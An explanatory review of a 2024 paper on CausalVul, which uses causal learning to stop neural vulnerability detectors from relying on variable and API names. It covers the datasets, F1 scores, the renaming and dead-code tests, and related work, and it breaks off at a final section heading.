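# Baishakhi Ray and co-authors on causal learning for software vulnerability detection

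## What does the paper ask, and what does a reader need to know first?

Vulnerability detection is the search for flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. Programmers have long used static analysers, which examine code without running it, and dynamic tools, which run the code and record what goes wrong. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on large collections of functions that people have labelled as vulnerable or not, so that the networks learn to predict the labels of other functions. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* is about what such networks learn. Md Mahbubur Rahman, Ira Ceka, Chengzhi Mao, Saikat Chakraborty, Baishakhi Ray and Wei Le presented it at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in Lisbon in April 2024.

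Ray and co-authors ask whether a detector that classifies a function correctly does so for the right reason. A network may correctly flag a function with a memory leak because of the leak, or because leaky functions in the training data happened to have variables with certain names. Testing on more code of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations, because the names still predict the label there. Testing on code from another project can, because its programmers name variables differently, and other projects are where people would want to use a detector.

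### Terms

In this paper, a vulnerability is a flaw in source code that an outsider could use to compromise the system. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of benchmark tasks for code models, lists examples such as resource leaks, use-after-free errors (the program keeps using memory it has released) and flaws that allow denial-of-service attacks.

Rahman and colleagues classify individual functions. They take this set-up from Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), whose paper *Devign* defined the task as binary classification: given a function c, predict a label y, where y = 1 means vulnerable and y = 0 means not. Many earlier detectors judged a whole source file or application, which leaves a developer with a lot of code to search. But a detector that receives one function at a time has no access to the code that calls that function, and some flaws arise from how two functions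 interact. Still, the *Devign* experiments show why a trained network is appealing. Cppcheck, a well-known open-source static analyser, found no vulnerable functions in three of the four projects.

A causal feature is a property of code that makes it vulnerable. The paper's running example is a short function that leaks memory. Code has to release the memory it allocates on every path through the function, and here the programmer misused `av_freep`, the call that should release it. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but does not cause the vulnerability. The function's variable names, `s`, `nbits` and `inverse`, have nothing to do with the leak, but renaming them reversed one detector's prediction.

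API names, the names of the library or project functions that the code calls, can be either causal or spurious. `av_freep` is causal in the example because the call runs and the mistake is in how the programmer used it. The same name would be spurious inside a block of code that never runs. Ray and her co-authors treat API names as a spurious feature. The sensible reading is that the mere presence of a name is poor evidence of a flaw, even though calls can matter to security.

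To tell causal features from spurious ones, Ray and co-authors edit code in ways that change how it looks but not what it does. These edits are called semantics-preserving perturbations. Examples include renaming a variable everywhere it appears in a function and adding calls behind a condition that is never true. The edits don't change whether a function is vulnerable, so if the detector's prediction changes, something other than the vulnerability must have caused it.

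### The three models

The paper's detectors start from three pretrained code encoders dating from 2020 to 2022. An encoder turns code into vectors of numbers that later layers can use. Pretraining is a first round of learning on large amounts of code without vulnerability labels.

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, trained a network of 125 million parameters on two tasks. The first was to fill in the 15% of tokens (words and code symbols) that had been hidden in functions with documentation, and the second was to spot tokens that a smaller model had swapped in. The training data were 2.1 million functions with documentation and 6.4 million without, in Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go. None were in C or C++, the languages of both vulnerability datasets in Ray and co-authors' paper, so a CodeBERT detector has to get whatever it learns about freeing memory in C largely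 from the labelled vulnerability data.

GraphCodeBERT (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) adds data flow, a graph that links each variable to the variables its value comes from. In the statement `v = max_value - min_value`, the graph has edges from `max_value` and `min_value` to `v`. During pretraining, the researchers hid some of these edges and had the network predict them. They used data flow because programmers do not always follow naming conventions, so a variable's name alone is a poor guide to what it means. This problem is directly relevant to the later paper.

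In *UniXcoder*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022) added code comments and the syntax tree, which records how statements nest inside one another. Writing the tree out as a sequence makes the input 70% longer, so they used it only in pretraining and used plain source code afterwards. If structure in pretraining were enough to stop a detector relying on names, changing the names should reduce the performance of GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder clearly less than that of CodeBERT.

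Researchers turn an encoder into a detector by attaching a small classification layer to its output and fine-tuning the whole model on labeled functions. Rahman and colleagues made ten passes over the training data and kept the version that scored best on a separate validation set. They call a detector trained this way, without the causal method, a vanilla model.

### The two datasets

Devign is both a vulnerability detector and the dataset that Zhou and colleagues built to train it. They began with commits (recorded changes to a project's code) whose messages contained security keywords such as "DoS" or "injection". Four professional security researchers then spent about 600 hours, over two rounds, deciding which commits fixed a vulnerability. Zhou and colleagues labeled the pre-fix version of each function changed by those fixes as vulnerable, and functions from the other commits as non-vulnerable.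 A fix can also change functions that had nothing wrong with them, which is one source of label errors.

The version in the 2024 paper has 27,318 functions from two C projects, QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, and FFmpeg, a multimedia library. About half of the functions are vulnerable. Rahman and colleagues put the share at 53.22%, but that figure is doubtful. Zhou and colleagues' own table for the two projects has 22,361 functions, counted after they removed those too large or awkward for their graph tools, and 10,068 of these (45%) are vulnerable. For both percentages to be right, about nine in ten of the functions missing from the smaller set would have to be vulnerable.

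Zhou and colleagues did not publish an official split into training and test data, so Lu and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the functions to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. The 2024 paper uses this split. The test functions come from the same two projects as the training functions and share their naming habits, so a detector's score does not drop if it relies on those habits rather than on the right reasons. The benchmark is still used, and *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes it as widely recognised.

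Big-Vul is larger and far less balanced. Fan, Li and colleagues (2020) built it in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* by following links from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database to the code changes behind each entry. They collected 3,754 vulnerabilities of 91 types from 348 GitHub projects. As Rahman and colleagues use it, the dataset has 188,636 functions, of which 5.78%, or roughly 10,900, are vulnerable. This mix is more realistic because flaws are rare in real software, but it also makes detection harder.

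### Precision, recall and F1

Take 1,000 functions of which 58 are vulnerable, about the share in Big-Vul. A detector flags 50 of them, and 20 of the flagged functions really are vulnerable. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 20 out of 50, or 0.40. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector finds, here 20 out of 58, or 0.34. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

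F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This detector's F1 is 0.37. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector has a high F1 only if both are high.

Accuracy would be misleading here. The detector gets 932 of the 1,000 functions right, but a program that never flags anything gets 942 right with a recall of zero.

F1 can mislead because it depends on the share of vulnerable functions in the data. A program that flags every function has perfect recall, and its precision equals that share. Its F1 is about 0.11 on data with Big-Vul's mix, 0.69 on data that is 53% vulnerable (the paper's figure for Devign), and 0.62 on data that is 45% vulnerable. An F1 between 0.60 and 0.70 on Devign therefore doesn't prove that a detector has learned anything about vulnerabilities, and F1 scores on the two datasets aren't comparable.

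### "Are We There Yet?"

Chakraborty and Ray had already raised the suspicion behind the 2024 paper in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection: Are We There Yet?* (2020), written with Rahul Krishna and Yangruibo Ding when all four were at Columbia University. They tested four detectors of the period, with published accuracies as high as 95%, on code from real projects. One test set was the QEMU and FFmpeg data, and the other was a new collection of 18,169 functions from the Chromium browser and Debian's Linux kernel, 9.16% of them vulnerable.

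Without retraining, the detectors' F1 scores on the real-world data were on average about 73% lower than the published scores. Retraining on that data narrowed the gap to about 54%. VulDeePecker, a detector from 2018, had a published precision of 86.9%. On the real-world data, its precision was 11.12% before retraining and 17.68% after.

The poor result had several causes, not all of them related to spurious features. After preprocessing, up to 68% of the items in the older datasets were duplicates, so a detector could see nearly the same item in training and testing. Vulnerable code also became rarer, which lowers precision even if the detector's error rates stay the same. That effect alone is too small to explain the result. VulDeePecker's original data was 31% vulnerable, and at its published error rates, a drop to 9% would have reduced precision to roughly 60%, far above 11%.

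Chakraborty and colleagues then examined which parts of the code most influenced a prediction. For detectors that read code as a sequence of tokens, they used Lemna, an algorithm that estimates each token's contribution. In one function, the flaw was in three calls to `sprintf`, which writes text into memory. The detector correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but the highest weights fell on two lines near the top that were unrelated to the flaw. The researchers saw similar behaviour in the other token-based detectors and concluded that the models were learning artefacts of the dataset, such as particular variable and function names. A graph-based detector did better on another example, placing its weight on lines that shared data with the faulty line.

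This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. The paper illustrates the point with only two functions, the weights are estimates from another algorithm, and a high weight on a line does not show that the verdict would change without it. Editing the code and recording the new verdict, as the 2024 paper does, is a more direct test.

Other studies had meanwhile hinted that code models rely on superficial features such as names. Lu and colleagues replaced function and variable names with neutral placeholders in a test of code search, where a model must find the Python function that matches a description. CodeBERT's score, on a scale where 1 means that the right function always comes first, fell from 0.869 to 0.507. Names are fair evidence in code search, because people name functions after what they do, but mostly not in vulnerability detection. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022),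 in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, reproduced nine detectors on Devign and Big-Vul and found low agreement among their outputs. According to Rahman and colleagues, that study also found that tokens such as "error" and "printf" often drove the predictions. The question apparently remained open after the 2024 paper, judging by the title of a later evaluation framework, *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025).

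### The authors and the grant

Ray is an associate professor of computer science at Columbia whose field is software engineering, with the aim of making software more reliable and secure. According to Columbia Engineering's *Baishakhi Ray* page, this extends to testing and debugging AI-driven systems, among them self-driving cars and malware detectors. In the 2024 paper Ray is one of six authors, and the claims belong to all of them. (The conference programme's entry for Rahman and colleagues places Ray at AWS AI Labs, Amazon's research group, where the paper itself has Columbia.)

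The paper combines three lines of earlier work. Rahman, the first author, and Le are at Iowa State University and had both worked on the study of nine detectors. Chakraborty, who had moved to Microsoft Research, was first author of "Are We There Yet?", with Ray as a co-author. Mao, at Columbia like Ceka and Ray, had applied causal learning to image recognition in 2022, and the authors cite that work as an inspiration for their method. The vision work did not try to identify which spurious features a model uses. Because names in code are discrete and can be swapped, the authors could look for such features explicitly and then target them with the method.

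The U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) supported part of the research under award 2313054. According to *Wei Le*, an Iowa State University news item about the award, the grant is worth $1.2 million, of which $533,995 goes to Iowa State. The project, "Learning Semantics of Code To Automate Software Assurance Tasks", runs from October 2023 to September 2027. Its abstract, on a Columbia University project page, lists the weaknesses that the 2024 paper addresses: current models generalize poorly to unseen projects and are not robust to small changes in source code. Two of the project's three parts aim to help models better learn what programs do, one by combining deep learning with static analysis and the other by using traces of running programs. The third is to identify the spurious features that current models use and to counter them with causal learning.

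## Do vulnerability detectors rely on variable and function names?

`av_fft_init` is a short function in FFmpeg that allocates memory, prepares it for a Fourier transform and returns a pointer to it. Rahman and colleagues ran a CodeBERT detector on it and got a probability of 0.9493 that the function is vulnerable, which agrees with its label. They then renamed the variables `nbits` to `dst0`, `inverse` to `out0` and `s` to `out1`. The probability dropped to 0.2270, so the detector classified the same code as safe.

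The paper calls the flaw in its example a memory leak, but it is hard to find a leak in the printed code, which frees the memory if the preparation fails and otherwise returns the pointer to the caller. This doesn't affect the test, because renaming the variables doesn't change the correct label.

A result on one function could be due to chance, so Rahman and colleagues set three conditions for calling a feature spurious. The edit must not change what the code does, the detector's prediction must change, and the substitute names must come from the training data. Without the last condition, a wrong prediction might only mean that the detector performs poorly on names that weren't in its training data. For a whole test set, the researchers treat a drop in F1 as the sign that predictions have changed. This measure can miss changes, because F1 can stay the same while individual predictions change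 in both directions.

### The three edits

Ray and co-authors first used NatGen, an existing tool for rewriting code, to rename variables and functions at random, but the detectors did about as well as before. They then designed edits in which the new names depended on whether the code was labeled vulnerable.

For PerturbVar, the researchers count how often each variable name occurs in the vulnerable and non-vulnerable training functions. They then replace the variable names in a vulnerable test function with random picks from the K most frequent names in the non-vulnerable class, leaving out any that also occur in the vulnerable class. Non-vulnerable test functions get names from the vulnerable class in the same way. K ranges from 5 to 100. The exclusion removes common names like `i`, so the inserted names are ones that appeared with only one label in training.

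PerturbAPI inserts function calls instead of changing names. The researchers rank calls by frequency in each class, vulnerable and non-vulnerable. To perturb a vulnerable function, they insert calls that are among the 100 most frequent in the non-vulnerable class but are not frequent in the vulnerable class. They do the reverse for non-vulnerable functions. They add five blocks at random positions, each with five different calls behind a condition that is never true. The calls are therefore dead code (code that never runs), and the function's behavior doesn't change. As a control, the researchers also insert random dead code.

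PerturbJoint applies PerturbAPI and then renames the variables as in PerturbVar. The table gives F1 scores for the vanilla models in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

| Test code | CodeBERT, Devign | CodeBERT, Big-Vul | UniXcoder, Devign | UniXcoder, Big-Vul | GraphCodeBERT, Devign | GraphCodeBERT, Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Random renaming | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
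| PerturbVar, top 5 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Random dead code | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| PerturbAPI | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| PerturbJoint, top 5 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

### What the scores show

Random renaming made no difference on Devign and lowered scores by 0.02 to 0.04 on Big-Vul. When names were replaced with the top five names of the opposite class, UniXcoder's score fell from 0.63 to 0.52 on Devign and from 0.38 to 0.18 on Big-Vul. The paper reports percentage points as "percent", so the 20% drop it describes on Big-Vul is a loss of more than half of UniXcoder's score.

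The gap between random and targeted renaming is the paper's best evidence that detectors rely on names. If detectors had trouble with any change of names, random renaming should have hurt them too. This assumes that the random edit replaced about as many variables as the targeted one, which the paper does not specify. Rahman and colleagues also say that performance falls further as K gets smaller and the names more common, but their numbers support this only loosely. UniXcoder scored 0.52 on Devign with the top 100 names, 0.56 with the top 25 and 0.52 again with the top 5.

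Pretraining on program structure did not reliably prevent a loss of performance. GraphCodeBERT lost somewhat less than CodeBERT, perhaps because it was trained on data flow, but UniXcoder lost more than CodeBERT on both datasets.

Misleading calls lowered scores much more than misleading variables did. PerturbAPI lowered UniXcoder's score from 0.63 to 0.34 on Devign and GraphCodeBERT's from 0.37 to 0.09 on Big-Vul, where a program that flags every function would score about 0.11. Random dead code reduced scores by at most 0.02, so the presence of dead code alone does not explain the drop.

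Rahman and colleagues do not say whether the random dead code in their control was as long as the inserted calls or contained as many calls. Length could matter because encoders of this kind read a limited number of tokens, often 512, and 25 extra calls could push part of a long function past the limit. A control with 25 calls chosen without regard to the label would separate the effect of the names from the effect of length.

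The two edits together gave the worst F1 scores, 0.22 on Devign and 0.05 on Big-Vul, both for UniXcoder. About 45% of the Devign functions are vulnerable, so an F1 of 0.22 means that UniXcoder missed at least seven in ten vulnerable functions. Its recall would be below 28% even if it had wrongly flagged every safe function.

GraphCodeBERT on Devign does not fit this pattern. Its F1 was 0.47 under PerturbAPI alone but 0.59 when the researchers also renamed variables using the top 100 names, so the second misleading edit apparently improved the detector. The joint score fell below 0.47 at only one of the seven values of K, where it was 0.45. The paper doesn't explain this. The new names may have pushed the detector towards flagging nearly everything as vulnerable, which alone earns an F1 of 0.6 or more on Devign. Precision and recall would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only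 F1 here.

### How much of this would happen in practice?

All three edits draw new names from a list that depends on each test function's true label. A programmer who renames variables while tidying up code has no such list, so the scores measure a worst case. The random rows in the table better indicate how the detectors would perform after ordinary refactoring.

Someone trying to hide a vulnerability knows the code is vulnerable and, with access to similar training data, could use names typical of safe code. But an attacker would have little reason to make safe functions look vulnerable, and the paper's scores combine both kinds of edit. The results are good evidence that these detectors learned to associate names with labels, but they don't show how much of a detector's normal score depends on those associations.

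Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Promises*, found large drops in accuracy without using the labels. They tested two transformer-based detectors, LineVul and a fine-tuned version of the code model CodeT5+, on the Big-Vul dataset. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on vulnerable functions and its accuracy on non-vulnerable ones, so guessing scores 50%. CodeT5+ scored 94.62% on the original code, but about 59% after a standard formatting tool changed the code's layout to any of four common styles. LineVul fell from 93.09% to between 57% and 59%.

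In a harsher test, Imgrund and colleagues also removed comments and renamed every variable to a random string of twelve letters. Both detectors then scored about 51% or less, no better than guessing. Reformatting the code had already caused most of the drop, so renaming accounts for at most eight or nine points, and removing comments may account for some of those. In a version of CodeT5+ trained on uniformly formatted code, renaming variables and removing comments lowered the score from about 66% to 56%.

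Imgrund and colleagues point out that layout can predict vulnerabilities because projects have their own coding styles. If one project contributes more vulnerable functions than another, its style will correlate with the label. In their example from PHP's source code, LineVul correctly flagged a function but put the most weight on a line that sets up a matrix, which had nothing to do with the flaw. The tokens with the highest weights in that line, `float` and some braces, had occurred together 198 times in vulnerable training functions and 67 times in the far more numerous safe ones. After small changes to style and notation, LineVul classified the function as clean.

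These results suggest that variable names are one cue among several. They do not contradict the finding that random renaming barely matters, because Rahman and colleagues used only names that the detector had seen in training, and a name made of twelve random letters is new to it. ReVeal, the graph-based detector from "Are We There Yet?", was less fragile than others under Rahman and colleagues' renaming, falling from 63.57% to 62.29%, although it started from a much lower score.

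### Removing the flaw instead

The edits described so far kept the flaw and changed something else. In *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025), Das, Fabiha and colleagues also did the reverse, removing the flaw and keeping the rest of the code. They trained five detectors on SARD, a US government collection of C and C++ programs with comments that mark the flaws. One program reserves 10 bytes of memory and then copies in ten integers, which need more space. Making the buffer big enough removes the flaw, so a detector that had learned to recognise overflows should then classify the code as safe.

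On average across the five detectors, about 84% of such repairs left the prediction unchanged, and LineVul's prediction never changed. Edits that altered the same code but kept the flaw changed only about 2% of predictions. Together, these results suggest that the predictions hardly depended on the flawed code, rather than that the detectors were robust to harmless edits. This is stronger evidence than a renaming test can give, because a detector could be sensitive to names and still recognise real flaws. However, SARD includes many synthetic programs, so the exact figures may not hold for real projects.

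Das and colleagues also replaced identifiers with neutral symbols, whereas PerturbVar uses names chosen to mislead. LineVul's precision fell by 67.69%, but that of SySeVR, another token-based detector, fell by only 6.70%. The researchers attribute the difference to SySeVR's preprocessing, which already replaces many names with symbols.

Das and colleagues also added `if(0==1) return;` at the start of each function. This line does nothing when the program runs, but it reduced recall by 29.04% for one graph-based detector and 21.38% for another. In 326 SARD files, the repaired version of a flaw contains a condition that can never be true, and Das and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned to treat such conditions as a sign of a repair. The drop in recall shows why Rahman and colleagues needed a dead-code control.

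### Large language models

Many people now look for vulnerabilities by prompting a general-purpose language model, without training it on labelled functions. PerturbVar does not transfer directly to this approach because it takes its lists of misleading names from a labelled training set.

Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, tested 22 models on the OWASP Benchmark, which has more than 2,000 Java test cases covering 11 types of vulnerability. They renamed variables, methods and classes, then asked the models to detect vulnerabilities without giving them examples. Among the ten best models, the change in F1 ranged from a gain of 0.01 to a loss of 0.06. GPT-5 went from 0.87 to 0.84, GPT-4o from 0.74 to 0.69 and Deepcoder, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 0.72 to 0.66. OpenAI's o3-mini stayed at 0.86.

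Not all of this stability is meaningful. Roughly half of the benchmark's cases are vulnerable, so flagging every case gives an F1 of nearly 0.7. GPT-4o-mini came close to doing this, with a recall of about 0.98 and a precision of about 0.54. Its F1 was 0.70 both before and after renaming, and had little room to fall. The results for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini are more informative, since all three scored well above the F1 from flagging every case and changed by 0.03 or less. But the new names were not chosen to mislead, and random renaming also had little effect on Rahman and colleagues' much smaller encoders.

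Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested the effect of misleading names on six language models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude 4 and Gemini, and on a UniXcoder detector fine-tuned on Big-Vul. They used 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions in each of C and C++, also from Big-Vul. Giving pointers and arrays names that suggest a vulnerability generally did not change the verdicts. Giving safe functions names that suggest danger, or vulnerable functions names that suggest safety, changed the verdicts of both the language models and UniXcoder.

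The variable attack failed even though PerturbVar cut UniXcoder's score by more than half on the same dataset. The two tests differ in several ways, but the choice of names is the most likely explanation. Wu and colleagues used words that would worry a human reader. Rahman and colleagues used names such as `out1` and `dst0`, which don't suggest safety to a reader but happened to be associated with one label in the training data. If this explanation is right, an attack that uses alarming words can miss a model's dependence on names.

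Wu and colleagues found relative losses in accuracy ranging from 4.4% for GPT-4o to 19.1% for Gemini, with 6.1% for UniXcoder, averaged over several attacks, not all of which involved names. Large language models were evidently not always robust. Size may still help. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were markedly less stable than larger ones, with diminishing returns above that size. The strongest effects in that study came from much heavier rewriting than renaming, such as mixing programming languages. All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

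The closest parallel to the 2024 paper is *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, in which Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on labelled code. Models trained on verdicts alone did well on vulnerable functions mixed with unrelated safe ones, but did worse after edits that preserved the code's meaning. They also flagged many functions whose flaw a patch had already removed, much like the detectors that ignored repairs in SARD. Training the models to write out their reasoning reduced these problems but made them miss more real vulnerabilities.

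## How does the causal-learning method work?

Rahman and colleagues' method, CausalVul, is meant to stop a detector relying on the names in code. It keeps the encoder's representation of the code and adds a small classifier with a separate input for names. At prediction time it averages over many values of that input, so that no single set of names determines the result. The justification comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to tell causes from correlations. Rahman and colleagues also considered randomising the names in the training data and retraining the detector, but thought this would take too long with large pretrained models.

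### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. Here X is a function's source code and Y is its label. An arrow runs from X to Y because the code determines whether there is a vulnerability. E is the environment the code comes from, with E = 0 for the training data and E = 1 for wherever people use the detector later. U stands for factors that vary with the environment but aren't recorded in the datasets, such as the programmers' habits and experience or the type of application. U affects the style of the variable names (M1) and the choice of API names (M2), which shape the code.

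U also has an arrow to Y. In the paper's example, junior developers often name a variable `myvar` and are also more likely to introduce vulnerabilities. The name and the vulnerabilities therefore occur together in the training data, and a network learns to use `myvar` as a predictor even though the name doesn't cause the vulnerabilities. The prediction fails in a project where experienced developers use that name. The same code then has a different probability of being vulnerable in each environment, so P(Y | X, E = 0) differs from P(Y | X, E = 1).

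Other work supports this account of why detectors fail on new projects. *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models* (2022) introduced a score for how strongly a token is tied to a label and to a particular project. The score correlated strongly with the models' behaviour, which suggests they relied on project-specific shortcuts.

### Averaging over names

P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of a vulnerability if someone set the code to x, regardless of who would normally write such code. Seeing x in a dataset gives clues about who wrote the code, and therefore about U, but setting the code to x does not. In the graph, "do" removes every arrow into X. Rahman and colleagues compare this to having an oracle write perfect, unbiased code.

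Nobody can run that experiment, so they estimate its result from existing data with the backdoor adjustment. A backdoor path is a route between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Here it leads from the code back to the names, from the names to U, and from U to the label. Holding the names fixed blocks this route, which gives the formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, M1, M2) × P(M1) × P(M2), summed over all values of M1 and M2

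For each combination of variable names and API names, the formula takes the probability that code x is vulnerable and weights it by how common those names are.

As an invented example of the effect, suppose two naming styles, A and B, are equally common, and a detector flags any function that scores above 0.5.

| Code | Score in style A | Score in style B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks memory | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
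| Sound | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Without averaging, the detector misses the leak in style B and wrongly flags sound code in style A. Averaging gives leaky code a score of 0.70 and sound code 0.35 in either style, so renaming the variables no longer changes the prediction.

The verdict must also be correct, which depends on the weights. If 94% of functions used style B, the leaky code would score 0.06 × 0.95 + 0.94 × 0.45 = 0.48. Renaming would still not change the score, but the detector would miss the leak in both styles.

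### Training and prediction

The classifier in CausalVul is a two-layer network that takes R and M joined together as input and outputs a probability for each label. R represents the function that the detector is judging, and comes from the encoder's last layer. M is meant to encode the names. It comes from running a different function, x', through only the first four of the encoder's twelve layers, because early layers tend to capture low-level features.

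During training, each function x gets a partner x' with the same label and some of the same names. The names are then available from M, while the flaw in x, which x' need not share, should be available only from R. The hope is that the classifier learns to take each from the corresponding input. Rahman and colleagues tried six ways of choosing x':

| Setting | How the method obtains x' |
|---|---|
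| Var1 | Choose the function that shares the most spurious variable names with x |
| Var2 | Choose a random function and replace up to k of its variable names with names from x |
| API1 | Choose the function that shares the most spurious API names with x |
| API2 | Choose a random function and insert k of the calls in x as dead code |
| API3 | Choose a random function and insert k calls from the 10% most frequent spurious API names as dead code |
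| Var+API | Choose a function as in Var1, then insert dead code as in API3 |

Unlike the others, API3 copies nothing from x. It inserts common spurious calls, whether or not x contains them. The researchers also tried this approach with variable names, but it did not give good results.

To judge a new function, the method computes R once and then draws K = 40 random functions from the training data, regardless of label. It computes M for each, gets 40 probabilities from the classifier, averages them with equal weight and chooses the label with the higher average. Common names come up more often in a random draw, so the method doesn't need to apply the weights P(M1) and P(M2) separately. Drawing whole functions also keeps each function's variable names and API names together. This improves on the formula, which treats the two as independent even though a project's variable names and calls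 are probably related.

### The original method for images

The algorithm comes from work on image recognition by Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*. (The 2024 paper cites a different work where it introduces the algorithm, apparently by mistake, but gives the right source in its related-work section.) Mao, Xia and colleagues started from the problem that a standard classifier learns to use the water that is usually in the background of waterbird photographs, and then fails on a waterbird standing on land.

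Their classifier receives a representation of the image it is classifying and small patches from a second image. The patches show colour and texture but little of the overall shape. In training, the second image comes from the same category as the first. At prediction, the method averages over random images from all categories. On bird photographs with unusual backgrounds, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 52.0% to 77.9%. A version that used one random image instead of averaging reached 71.6%, so most of the gain on this test came from the training step.

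Mao and colleagues prove that images and labels alone are not enough to identify the causal effect, so their formula needs further assumptions. An image must divide into causal and spurious factors, and the representation R must keep all the information about the causal ones. The classifier must then take the causal factors from R and the spurious ones from the second image. They argue plausibly, but do not prove, that a small network will tend to learn to do this, because once it has learned the background from the patches, learning it again from R does not reduce its errors further.

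### Do the assumptions hold for code?

R comes from the whole function, so it still contains the names. Averaging cancels only what the classifier takes from M. If the classifier also picks up `nbits` from R, that influence is in all 40 predictions and remains after averaging. Nothing in the training objective discourages this, and R is the better source for the names in x because x' may share only a few of them.

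Rahman and colleagues assume that R has captured the causal features. They acknowledge that they are "not sure if that's the case", but point to their improved results. Those results could instead have improved because a second input that keeps changing makes the classifier less dependent on any single cue.

M is also a problem because it contains much more than names. Image patches hide most of a bird's shape, but the encoder's first four layers process all of x', including any faulty line. CausalVul has no step that separates the names from the rest.

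This matters because x' always has the same label as x in training. The classifier could reduce its errors by predicting the label of x' and using it for x. The paper doesn't discuss this shortcut, which would be useless at prediction time, when x' is a random function whose label is unrelated to x's.

If M reveals the label of x', the average depends on which functions the method draws. About half of the Devign functions are vulnerable, so the effects of vulnerable and safe functions should roughly cancel. In Big-Vul only 5.78% are vulnerable, so a draw of 40 contains about two of them on average, and roughly one draw in eleven contains none. Scores would then lean towards "safe" for every function, much as they did when 94% of functions used style B, and the detector could miss real vulnerabilities. The size of this effect in practice is unknown. A simple test would be to draw equal numbers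 of vulnerable and safe functions and check whether the scores change.

The method treats API names as spurious, although `av_freep` is causal in the memory-leak example and Rahman and colleagues note that some APIs are more likely than others to introduce vulnerabilities. Averaging over calls discards the evidence in these names unless the classifier can recover it from R.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2023), which proposed an earlier causal method called CREAM, points out that variable names can also be informative, because a name can reflect what the program does. CREAM therefore models the misleading part of names separately during training, to try to keep the useful part.

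The causal graph also has a problem. In the image version, a new environment changes how images are produced but not how people label them, so the causal effect stays the same. In the code version, the environment E influences U, and U influences Y, so a new environment can change P(Y | do(X = x)) even after the arrows into X are removed. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless treat this quantity as invariant.

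Dropping the arrow from U to Y would fix this, and is arguably justified, because whether a given piece of code leaks memory doesn't depend on who wrote it. But then there would be no backdoor path left to block. Names would mislead the detector only because it had learned a poor rule from limited data, and the backdoor formula would not explain why averaging helps.

Even if the arrow stays, the mathematics requires names to be the only route from U to the code. Formatting tests by Imgrund and colleagues suggest they aren't, because layout also reflects a project's habits. The paper leaves adding further spurious features to future work. CausalVul may still be a useful training technique, but the mathematics does not guarantee that it removes the influence of names.

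### Later methods

*Snopy*, a 2024 paper by Cao, Sun and colleagues, criticises CausalVul, arguing that testing for every possible spurious feature would take hundreds of variants of the code and that some names are useful. In their example from the Linux kernel, the variable name `uri_len` helps to reveal a possible buffer overflow.

Snopy uses the patch that fixed each known vulnerability to find the relevant lines. Before training, it keeps those lines and the code connected to them and deletes the rest of the vulnerable function. A graph network then learns to separate the causal parts from the spurious ones, and to make the same prediction when it combines the causal part with spurious parts from other functions. The finished detector has to analyze whole functions, because code with an undiscovered flaw has no patch.

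Snopy's F1 was 0.68 on Devign, 0.42 on Big-Vul and 0.38 on DiverseVul, another collection of C and C++ functions. The best of nine other detectors scored 0.66, 0.37 and 0.35. Cao and colleagues did not compare Snopy with CausalVul. Without the step that recombines causal and spurious parts, Snopy's F1 on Big-Vul fell by about 30%.

CausalCode, the method in *A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models* (2025), generates altered training examples to break up spurious correlations. It also trains the model with a regularisation term that favours representations based on causal features. In tests with CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, it improved robustness more than earlier methods did. The tests covered detecting defects, classifying code by what it does, translating code and repairing it.

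In *VISION*, Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025) trained a detector on pairs of nearly identical functions with opposite labels. To make each pair, they had GPT-4o-mini edit an original function slightly to introduce or remove a flaw. All the flaws were failures to check input properly. When trained only on original functions, the detector was 51.8% accurate and classified both functions correctly in 4.5% of pairs. Training on a mixture of original and edited functions raised these figures to as much as 97.8% and 95.8%.

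Those scores are hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini wrote 13,349 of the 13,778 vulnerable functions in the dataset. A detector could get about 97% of the pairs right just by flagging whatever the language model had written. Egea and colleagues repeated the rarer kinds of example in training, which should weaken this shortcut, but the test set apparently has the same imbalance as the full dataset. Separate scores for the few hundred pairs in which a human wrote the vulnerable function would show how much the detector had learned about vulnerabilities themselves.

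## Did the method make detectors better, and has the result held up?

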